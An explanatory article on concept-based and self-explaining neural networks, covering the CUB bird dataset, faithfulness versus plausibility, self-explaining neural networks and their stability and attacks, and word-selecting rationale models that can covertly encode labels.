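# Concept-based and self-explaining neural networks: how they work, how they are tested, and how faithful they are

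## What counts as a concept, and when does a network explain itself?

A neural network that classifies photographs turns pixels into a label without giving a reason for it. Concept-based and self-explaining neural networks supply a reason in terms that people already use. For example, a bird is a cardinal because it has a red crest and a thick orange bill. Some of these networks compute the reason as a step toward the label, and others produce it alongside the label. Researchers also search inside ordinary trained networks for whatever corresponds to "crest" or "red". The difficulty in all of this work is that a reason can sound right but have little to do with the computation that produced the label.

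The field is young and growing fast. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys one popular design, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. It covers two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### The bird photographs

Much of the research on images uses a single dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to annotate them. The workers marked 15 body parts in each photograph and answered 28 questions about it, such as the colour of the belly, with 15 colours to choose from. The possible answers make 312 yes-or-no attributes. Even expert bird watchers struggle to tell many of the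 sparrows apart. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, a collection on which many image networks first train, so a network may already have trained on some of the test photographs.

Researchers who study concepts rarely use the 312 attributes as the workers recorded them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual version to Koh and colleagues, who took a majority vote within each species and then dropped the attributes that remained in too few species. That left 112 concepts, with names like "has_wing_color_red". Every photograph of a species has the same 112 values, so a bird is labelled with a leg colour even when grass hides its legs. Saralajew and colleagues compared these species-level labels with the workers' answers for individual photographs and found agreement on about 82%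 of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers marked as certain raised the figure to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. The vote also erases differences between the sexes. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, but they have identical labels.

### Inside the network

An image network consists of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The number that a unit in a layer outputs for a given photograph is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the design behind most work on CUB, the units belong to filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that the network slides across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

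$$a_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c,p,q} w_{c,p,q}\, x_{c,\,i+p,\,j+q}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ holds the filter's weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $c$ runs over the input's channels, which are red, green and blue in the first layer and the previous layer's filters after that. The values $a_{ij}$ form the filter's feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each location. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and each gives a 14-by-14 feature map for a photograph of standard size. Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that early filters mostly respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

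The 512 activations at one location in that last layer form a vector $h$, a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is another vector $v$ with 512 entries, and the sum $h \cdot v = \sum_k h_k v_k$ measures how far the activations lie along it. If $v$ has a 1 for one filter and zeros elsewhere, the direction is that filter, but a direction usually mixes many filters. Barez and colleagues report that one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. This is why researchers moved from single units to directions. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, may therefore correspond to one unit or to a direction across hundreds of units.

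### Where and what

A common way to explain an image classifier uses pixels rather than concepts. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its influence on the prediction; one simple version measures how much the label's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents such a map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but it could not show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much either mattered compared with the plumage. Maps for other bird species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body.

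*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. *CRAFT* (2022) describes the problem in terms the field has adopted, saying that heat maps give the "where" but not the "what".

Concepts are meant to identify what in an image a network used for its prediction. Achtibat and colleagues split the flicker's heat map into one map per filter and, for each filter, collected the reference photographs in which it had mattered most. This divided the prediction into concepts they called "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dots on the bird's body were the most relevant feature, which would have been hard to guess from the original heat map because it was centred on the head.

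### Three ways to define a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description. This definition is reasonable but leaves open how researchers pick out a particular concept. In practice, they do so in three ways.

The most direct way to specify a concept is to name it. For example, someone writes down "red wing" and people label the photographs that show one. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls these symbolic concepts. It lists "textual concepts" separately, though these are also names, written by a language model instead of a person.

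Classifiers built on named attributes predate the current wave of deep learning. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used them to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. The system learned attributes such as shape and colour from other images, then identified each new animal using a person's description of it in those attributes. Their dataset has 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, with 85 attribute values per class rather than per photograph. CUB users later took the same shortcut. Also in 2009, Kumar, Berg and colleagues, in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "bangs" and "wearing hat", then compared the scores to decide whether two photographs showed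 the same person. This cut the error rate by 23.92% against the best earlier method. Neither project aimed to explain its decisions, and Kumar and colleagues fed their readable scores into a nonlinear classifier that was not itself readable. They also took the word "attributes" and the training method from earlier work on searching databases of faces, so 2009 is only an approximate starting date.

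A second way to define a concept is with examples instead of a word. Kumar and colleagues also did this, because many cues to a person's identity are hard to put into words. Their "simile" classifiers learned what one reference person's nose or mouth looks like from up to 600 photographs, then scored how closely a new face resembled it. The present-day counterpart is the concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activation space that separates a user's examples from other images. The concept's meaning therefore depends on which examples the user chose and which images the user contrasted them with.

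The pattern can also come first and the name afterwards. Training or a clustering algorithm produces a filter, a group of similar images or a stored image patch, and a person then looks at it and names it. Poeta and colleagues give the examples of a cluster of green birds and a patch showing a hooked beak. The name is a guess about the pattern. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on "our subjective understanding of the representative examples".

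### A unit for "red", or for "cardinal"?

Suppose a unit in a bird classifier activates most strongly on photographs of male cardinals. Its concept could be "red" or "cardinal", and we can't tell which from these photographs because every bird in them is both. We would need to test the unit on birds that have only one of these properties, such as red birds of other species.

| Response to a scarlet tanager (red, not a cardinal) | Response to a female cardinal (mostly brown) | Likely reading |
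| --- | --- | --- |
| strong | weak | red |
| weak | strong | cardinal |
| strong | strong | both, so perhaps polysemantic |
| weak | weak | only the combination, a red cardinal |

The word "perhaps" is there because Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour for both. Testing this here would mean raising the activation by hand and checking whether the scores for "cardinal" and for other red species go up.

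Each way of defining a concept can fail on this unit. If most of the cardinal photographs in CUB show males, the majority vote labels the brown females red as well, so a unit that detects only cardinals will be scored as detecting red. A user whose examples of "red" are nearly all cardinals will get a direction that could represent either the color or the species. A person who names the unit from its top images could justify "red" and "cardinal" equally well. There may also be no correct choice between the two. If the network's training photographs contained no brown cardinals and no other red birds, distinguishing the color from the species would not have improved its performance in training.

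The "red spot" filter was also relevant at the flicker's tail, where the bird has a streak of red. This is useful evidence that the filter responds to colour rather than to a "pattern on a flicker's head".

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier papers often treated as the same. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

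A bird classifier could be paired with a text generator trained on sentences by ornithologists. For a photograph of a cardinal, the generator might write "red crest, black face, thick bill". This describes the bird accurately, but the generator would have written the same thing even if the classifier had relied on a garden feeder in the background. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of set-up as their example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

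An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Rudin describes a medical network that turned out to be picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the type of equipment. "The score is high because of the word 'portable'" would be a faithful explanation and worth having, even though a radiologist would find it absurd.

So asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. Measuring whether it helps them doesn't test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

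Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that none will be perfectly faithful, and they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. There is still no settled way to measure this. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. At minimum, it must be possible for an explanation method to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights, which means they do not describe the network.

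### By design, afterwards, and "self-explaining"

A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a network that was not trained to explain itself. A model that explains by design has the explanation built into its structure or its training. This distinction is clear for decision trees but less clear for concept-based models because, as Poeta and colleagues point out, they are still deep networks with one readable layer. Poeta and colleagues call them transparent only "to some extent".

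The word "self-explaining" adds to the confusion, because people use it for three different things:

- The explanation computes the prediction. The network scores "red crest" and "thick bill", and nothing except those scores reaches the final step. Change a score and the label can change.
- The explanation accompanies the prediction. One part of the network picks the species and another writes a sentence about it. Delete the sentence and the label stays as it was.
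- A person reads the explanation off the network's features. Training has pushed a filter to respond only to heads, say, so its feature map shows where the head is. Whether the label depends on that filter is a separate matter.

Only the first of these ties the explanation to the output by construction, and only from the concept scores onwards. How the network gets from pixels to a score for "red crest" is as hard to understand as in any other network.

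### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a well-known case for building models that are interpretable from the start. The paper, which came out in a journal in 2019, is about high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis. Its main premises are these:

1. Accuracy often does not require a black box. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.
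2. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when.
3. Even an explanation that gets the predictions right may use the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the formula could have worked well even if COMPAS ignored race beyond those correlations.
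4. Accurate interpretable models probably exist for many problems. A finite dataset usually leaves room for many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set is likely to include a simple one.

Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) words the proposal more strictly, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

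The second premise, that explanations lose information, does not show that they are wrong, because an explanation can describe one part of a network correctly and omit the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same observation and conclude only that faithfulness comes in degrees.

The first premise is strongest for tables of meaningful facts about people and weaker for photographs. Knab and colleagues write that fully interpretable models commonly lose accuracy and that full interpretability is often impractical for images. A concept bottleneck model loses accuracy because it predicts the label only from the concepts, so it can't use anything in the photograph that the concepts omit. On CUB the loss could be large. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' attribute answers alone, and the best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. Noise in the answers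 lowers that figure, but published concept models report 70% or more.

Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches from training photographs and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the black boxes it came from, and that its explanations "are the actual computations of the model". That is true of the addition, but the similarities come from an ordinary deep network, so a reader still has to guess what the network is comparing, as with a heat map. Rudin also has to guess when describing one example, in which the top prototype "seems to be" comparing the bird's head with a clay-colored sparrow's and the last one "seems to consider the abdomen and leg".

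Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. Their example is attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

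## Can a network compute its prediction from its own explanation?

A linear model computes its prediction directly from its explanation. It multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

In a linear model, anyone who knows the coefficients knows the whole computation. If $x_1$ is a defendant's number of past offences and $\theta_1$ is 0.3, each offence adds 0.3 to the score. But linear models are too simple to classify photographs well from their pixels. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), designed to keep the readable form of a linear model and add the flexibility of a deep network.

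### Loosening a linear model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first let the coefficients depend on the input, so that $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,x_i$, with a neural network computing $\theta(x)$. Past offences can now count heavily for one person and lightly for another. On its own, this change loses most of the linear model's readability, because almost any function $F(x)$ fits the formula. If $\theta_1(x) = F(x)/x_1$ wherever $x_1$ is not zero, and the other coefficients are zero, the "linear model" is $F$. They concede that this version is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, so they require the coefficients to change slowly between similar inputs.

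They also replaced the raw inputs with concepts, since a single pixel means little to a person:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

A concept encoder computes the values $h_i(x)$, which measure how strongly each concept is present. A relevance network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$, one per concept for each possible label. It takes the image as its input, not the concept values. An aggregator $g$ then combines the products $z_i = \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. In the experiments it is a plain sum, but the formal definition allows other choices under five conditions:

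1. $g$ is monotone and additively separable, so each product enters through its own term and concepts do not interact.
2. $g$ never decreases when some $z_i$ increases.
3. Near any input $x_0$, the coefficients change at most in proportion to the concept values: $\|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|$ for some number $L$, which may differ from one $x_0$ to another.
4. Each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of $x$.
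5. The number of concepts $k$ is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. A sum satisfies the first two conditions automatically, and anyone can check the fifth by counting the pairs. The fourth condition matters most, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave it to whoever builds the model.

### What the training rewards

A SENN learns by minimising three terms together:

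$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

The first is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second enforces the third condition indirectly. If the coefficients were constant around $x$, the prediction could change only through the concepts, and its gradient would be $\theta(x)^\top J^h_x$, where $J^h_x$ collects the derivatives of the concept values with respect to the input. The penalty is the distance from that ideal:

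$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

When the aggregator is a sum, the product rule reduces this to $\|\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)\|$, the part of the model's sensitivity that comes from changes in the coefficients. This is weaker than the third condition because coefficients can still change if their effects cancel, and the coefficient of a concept whose value is zero can change freely. The penalty also doesn't prevent the concept values from changing abruptly.

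The last term governs the concepts. A decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the concept values alone, so those values must preserve information about it. A sparsity term keeps most concept values near zero, so that a few concepts describe each image. Neither constraint gives a concept a meaning, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let a person interpret each concept from the training images on which it scores highest.

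### Deleting a concept

Suppose a SENN scores a photograph for "cardinal" using three concepts, which someone has named "red crest", "long legs" and "thick bill". The encoder gives $h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6)$ and the relevance network gives $\theta = (2, -1, 0.5)$. The score is $1.8 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.9$.

| Concept | Value $h_i$ | Coefficient $\theta_i$ | Contribution | Score without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
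| red crest | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| long legs | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| thick bill | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Removing the red crest leaves a score of 0.1, so the concept with the largest coefficient also had the largest effect on the score. This is a deletion test, which measures how much a prediction changes after removing what is important according to its explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the test to measure faithfulness by removing features one at a time, recording the drop in the predicted label's probability, and correlating those drops with the relevance scores. They tested SENN and two popular post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, on small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. LIME fits a simple model to a black box's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. The researchers also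 tested a SENN with learned concepts on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

A SENN can hardly fail this test. Its score is a sum, so deleting concept $i$ lowers the score by exactly $\theta_i h_i$. In the cardinal example, the drops correlate perfectly with the contributions and at 0.96 with the coefficients. A high correlation therefore confirms that the contributions add up to the score, but we can't use it to predict how the model would score a photograph of a bird without a crest, because the relevance network would receive a different image and could change all three coefficients.

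The deletion test has a different problem for ordinary networks, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues demonstrated on ImageNet photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from showing the first network a kind of image it had never seen, rather than from lost information. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining after every deletion. Under that test, three common heat-map methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. A drawback of this method is that the retrained network is no longer the one that the heat map was explaining.

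Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise the same objection to deleting concepts inside a trained network. They add that setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it or may disturb other concepts. SENN avoids part of this difficulty because it only sums the terms after the deletion, so no later layer has to process an unfamiliar input.

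### Accuracy

On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's model, SENN, classified 99.11% of test digits correctly without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. On data about defendants with their COMPAS risk scores, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They describe its results on the UCI datasets as competitive, and a moderate penalty often improved accuracy there. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, SENN reached 78.56%, which they considered normal for a model of that size.

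Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, later compared SENN with networks that they trained only for accuracy:

| Dataset | Trained only for accuracy | SENN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3% | 85.5% |

The claim that SENN loses no accuracy holds on two of the four datasets, and the CIFAR-10 gap is about seven points. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, four graduate students rebuilt SENN from scratch. Their version matched the original accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS but lost considerably more accuracy when they strengthened the penalty.

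### Stability

The case for steady coefficients rests on how unsteady other explanations are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the classifier's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The heat map changed drastically. To put a number on this, they searched the neighbourhood of an input for the point that changes the explanation most relative to the change in the input. For SENN they adapted the ratio:

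$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|\theta(x') - \theta(x)\|}{\|h(x') - h(x)\|}$$

Lower values mean more stable explanations, and SENN did far better than LIME, SHAP and the other methods in every comparison. In the poster for the SENN paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give results for one image of a handwritten 7, with values of 0.01 for SENN, 6.23 for LIME and between 0.91 and 1.66 for five other methods.

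The image comparison is unfair because the other methods' ratios divide by the change in pixels, while SENN's divides by the change in concept values. If a little noise moves both the coefficients and the concept values by 0.1, SENN's ratio is 1. If the same noise moves the coefficients by 0.1 but the concept values by 10, the ratio drops to 0.01, so a model with unstable concepts would look better. This problem doesn't arise on tabular data, where the concepts are the inputs, and I see no reason to doubt SENN's advantage there.

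Stability is also different from faithfulness. An explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. If a model reacts to background noise, a faithful explanation has to include the noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this and suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see such artefacts, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that leaves them out.

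### Where the coefficients and concepts come from

Kumar and Ahuja's claim that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check faithfulness holds for the final sum, but two neural networks compute the terms of that sum. A user can see that "red crest" had a coefficient of 2, but not why. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that having a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, since their values may reflect spurious correlations.

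The relevance network is also larger than the concept encoder. In the CIFAR-10 model, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, while the relevance network has five with up to 512. Because the relevance network takes the image as input, pixels can affect the label through the coefficients as well as through the concepts. A SENN could in principle tell a 7 from a 2 mostly by changing its coefficients. The gradient penalty does not rule this out, because it only keeps the coefficients steady around each image. The reconstruction term does not rule it out either, because it makes the concept values informative without making the label depend on them.

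The names of the concepts are also guesses. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret one MNIST concept as diagonal strokes because its top images are mostly 7s with such strokes, but "7" would fit those images too. Parekh and colleagues had the same problem with their own system, where the top images for one feature showed white dogs. The feature seemed to respond to the area around the eyes and nose, but they saw this only after generating an image to activate it more strongly. They also found that, with a low threshold for relevance, most of SENN's concepts often counted as relevant to a prediction, which makes the explanation long.

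The graduate students had trouble finding any example whose explanation made sense. They replaced the concept encoder with one that encourages each concept to vary independently, but the concepts still overlapped. Later work on concept bottleneck models also found that SENN recovered known concepts poorly.

### The 2019 attack

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the part that the gradient penalty leaves unprotected. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code. Then they took an image of a 9 and searched for small pixel changes, none larger than 0.3, that would bring its concept values close to those of a 2 while the predicted label stayed the same:

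$$\min_{x^*}\; \|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_y(f(x^*), y)$$

Here $x_t$ is the 2 and $x^*$ is the altered 9. The search found an altered image that still looked like a 9 and that the network still labelled 9, but whose concept values resembled those of the 2.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack across the test set. An altered digit's concept values were typically closer to those of some digit from a different class than an unaltered digit's were to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

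They had expected the coefficients to shift toward those of a 2 as well, but the coefficients changed little. The concept values had moved most of the way to those of a 2, yet the label still matched the coefficients. At least for these images, the relevance network seems to have determined much of the prediction. The attack does not prove this in general, because it searched specifically for changes that would preserve the label.

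They also attacked an earlier network that compares a digit with 15 stored prototypes. Its coefficients are fixed, so its instability ratio is zero for every input, which is the best possible value. But they altered an image of a 2 so that its closest prototype was a 0, while the network still labelled it 2.

These results are much stronger evidence against the stability of the explanations than against their faithfulness, because the network did compute its label from the strange concept values. But a user can no longer make sense of those values. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept encoder on attacked images, or limiting how fast its values can change with the pixels. The concern also applies to newer designs. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) develops attacks that perturb the concept values of bottleneck models.

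### Fixing the coefficients

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) replaces the opaque relevance network with constant coefficients for each class. Each coefficient is positive, negative or zero, and the nonzero ones all have the same size. The model has 50 features and uses about five per class. It labelled 85.9% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the figures were 74.3% and 76.1%.

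Q-SENN was also tested on a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 39.4% and Q-SENN's to 67.3%, so the restriction seems to have discouraged reliance on the background. A successor, *QPM* (2025), chooses exactly five features per class by solving an optimisation problem. People can easily follow the last step of either model, but they still have to work out what the features represent.

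### Are ordinary image classifiers already self-explaining?

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, argue that many standard convolutional networks already have this structure. Such a network ends by averaging its activation vectors $h_r$ over the $R$ positions in the image and multiplying the average by a weight vector $c_j$ for each class. The order of those two operations makes no difference:

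$$\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r\Big)\cdot c_j \;=\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(h_r \cdot c_j\big)$$

The right-hand side compares every position with $c_j$ and averages the results. If we treat $c_j$ as a prototype of the class and the product as a similarity, the ordinary classifier is a prototype model.

The algebra is correct, and it also bears on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition. An ordinary classifier of this kind adds up its terms and has fixed coefficients, so it meets their first three conditions without any special training. It fails the other two, because it may have 512 features and nobody has shown that each is interpretable. If an ordinary network can meet every condition that has a mathematical form, those conditions are not enough to make a model self-explaining, and the definition must depend on what the features mean.

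Boubekki and Clemmensen found that the weight vectors make poor prototypes. On CUB, the average cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and its own images was 0.51, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They replaced the weights with the centres of clusters of training images, five per species. This raised the similarity to 0.87 and lowered accuracy only from 79.1% to 78.6%. When they had each position in the image vote for its nearest cluster, accuracy was 75.2%. Adding activations from earlier layers gave more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

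They conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently black boxes. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the layers that produce $h_r$ are still opaque. The cluster-based classifier is also a new model, which *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) acknowledges in introducing the method. It reuses the original network's features but computes its predictions differently, so it may label a bird a sparrow for different reasons, even when the two models agree on the label.

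## Can a network be trained to give its reasons in words?

The concepts in a SENN have no names, so a person has to guess what each one means. A network that gives its reasons in words, which researchers call rationales, leaves less to guess. Some networks select words from the input as the rationale, and others write a new sentence.

### Selecting words from a text

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a text classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and keeps a few words, and a predictor makes its prediction from those words alone. In a beer review, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" should be enough to predict a high rating for appearance.

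Nobody shows the selector examples of good reasons. Both networks learn from the ratings alone, by minimising the expected cost of a selection:

$$\|\hat y(z,x)-y\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ holds the true ratings, $\hat y$ is the predictor's output, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises every word kept. The third penalises each switch between kept and dropped words, which favours phrases. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a review creates two switches, while keeping three scattered words creates six. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so the total penalty from the second and third terms is $7\lambda_1$ for the phrase and $15\lambda_1$ for the scattered words.

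Each word is either selected or not, so the loss has no gradient with respect to $z$. Training therefore samples selections from the selector's probabilities and makes those with lower loss more likely.

The test used 994 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate in which people had marked which sentences described which aspect of the beer. Precision is the share of selected words that fell in the right sentences. Lei and colleagues compared their selector with a network that ranks words by attention:

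| Aspect | Words kept | Precision, selector | Precision, attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 14% | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% |

These are good results for a system that never trained on a marked sentence. But precision measures plausibility, because it compares the selection with people's judgement. It is also lenient, since a selected comma from the sentence about appearance counts as correct.

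The argument for faithfulness is that the predictor never receives the words the selector drops, so those words cannot directly influence its calculation. They can still influence which words the predictor receives, because the selector reads the full text.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, half are negative, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The selector works out the label from the whole text. It then keeps one full stop if the review is positive and one comma if it is negative. The predictor soon learns the code, and the pair is as accurate as the selector's own hidden classification. The punctuation has nothing to do with the beer:

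$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{the review contains a full stop}) = 0.5$$

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{the selector kept a full stop}) = 1$$

The penalties in the objective even encourage this. Keeping "thick creamy head" adds a penalty of $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while keeping only a full stop adds at most $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$. If both lead to the right answer, keeping the full stop gives the lower loss.

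Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of this kind of label signalling, which they call encoding. Let $x_v$ be the selected words and let $E_v$ equal 1 when the selector picks exactly the positions $v$. The explanation encodes if the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known:

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

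In other words, the fact that the selector chose these words reveals something about the label that the words themselves do not.

A selector, the network that picks words as the rationale, can learn to signal the label through its choice of words instead of picking the words that justify it. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave a selector the label predicted from the full text as an extra input. On short passages about a beer's appearance, the predictor, which saw only the selected words, reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight words, against 87.1% from the whole passage. But another network given only the dropped words reached 85.8%. When the selection was random, the dropped words gave 83.1%, so the trained selector left out more useful content than a random one. For one negative review, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

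In a more extreme case, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used an earlier method, L2X, to train a selector that kept a single pixel of each MNIST image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position. They then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random subsets of pixels, which had therefore never learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely above guessing. They also proved that, when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector for this kind of objective keeps at most one feature.

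Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, report that a predictor can learn from meaningless fragments even when the selector has no incentive to help it. They trained one predictor on a randomly selected tenth of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the 95% accuracy did not carry over to validation reviews, so the first predictor may have memorised the training set. The full-text predictor had also never trained on fragments, which is the problem Hooker and colleagues found with deletion tests.

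### Repairs, and what they leave open

Yu and colleagues' fix adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words the selector drops. Training penalizes the selector unless this network does worse than the main predictor by some margin, so the selector has to choose the useful words. On the appearance passages, accuracy from the dropped words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell by less than two points. On full reviews, the precision of the selected words rose from 68% to 86%.

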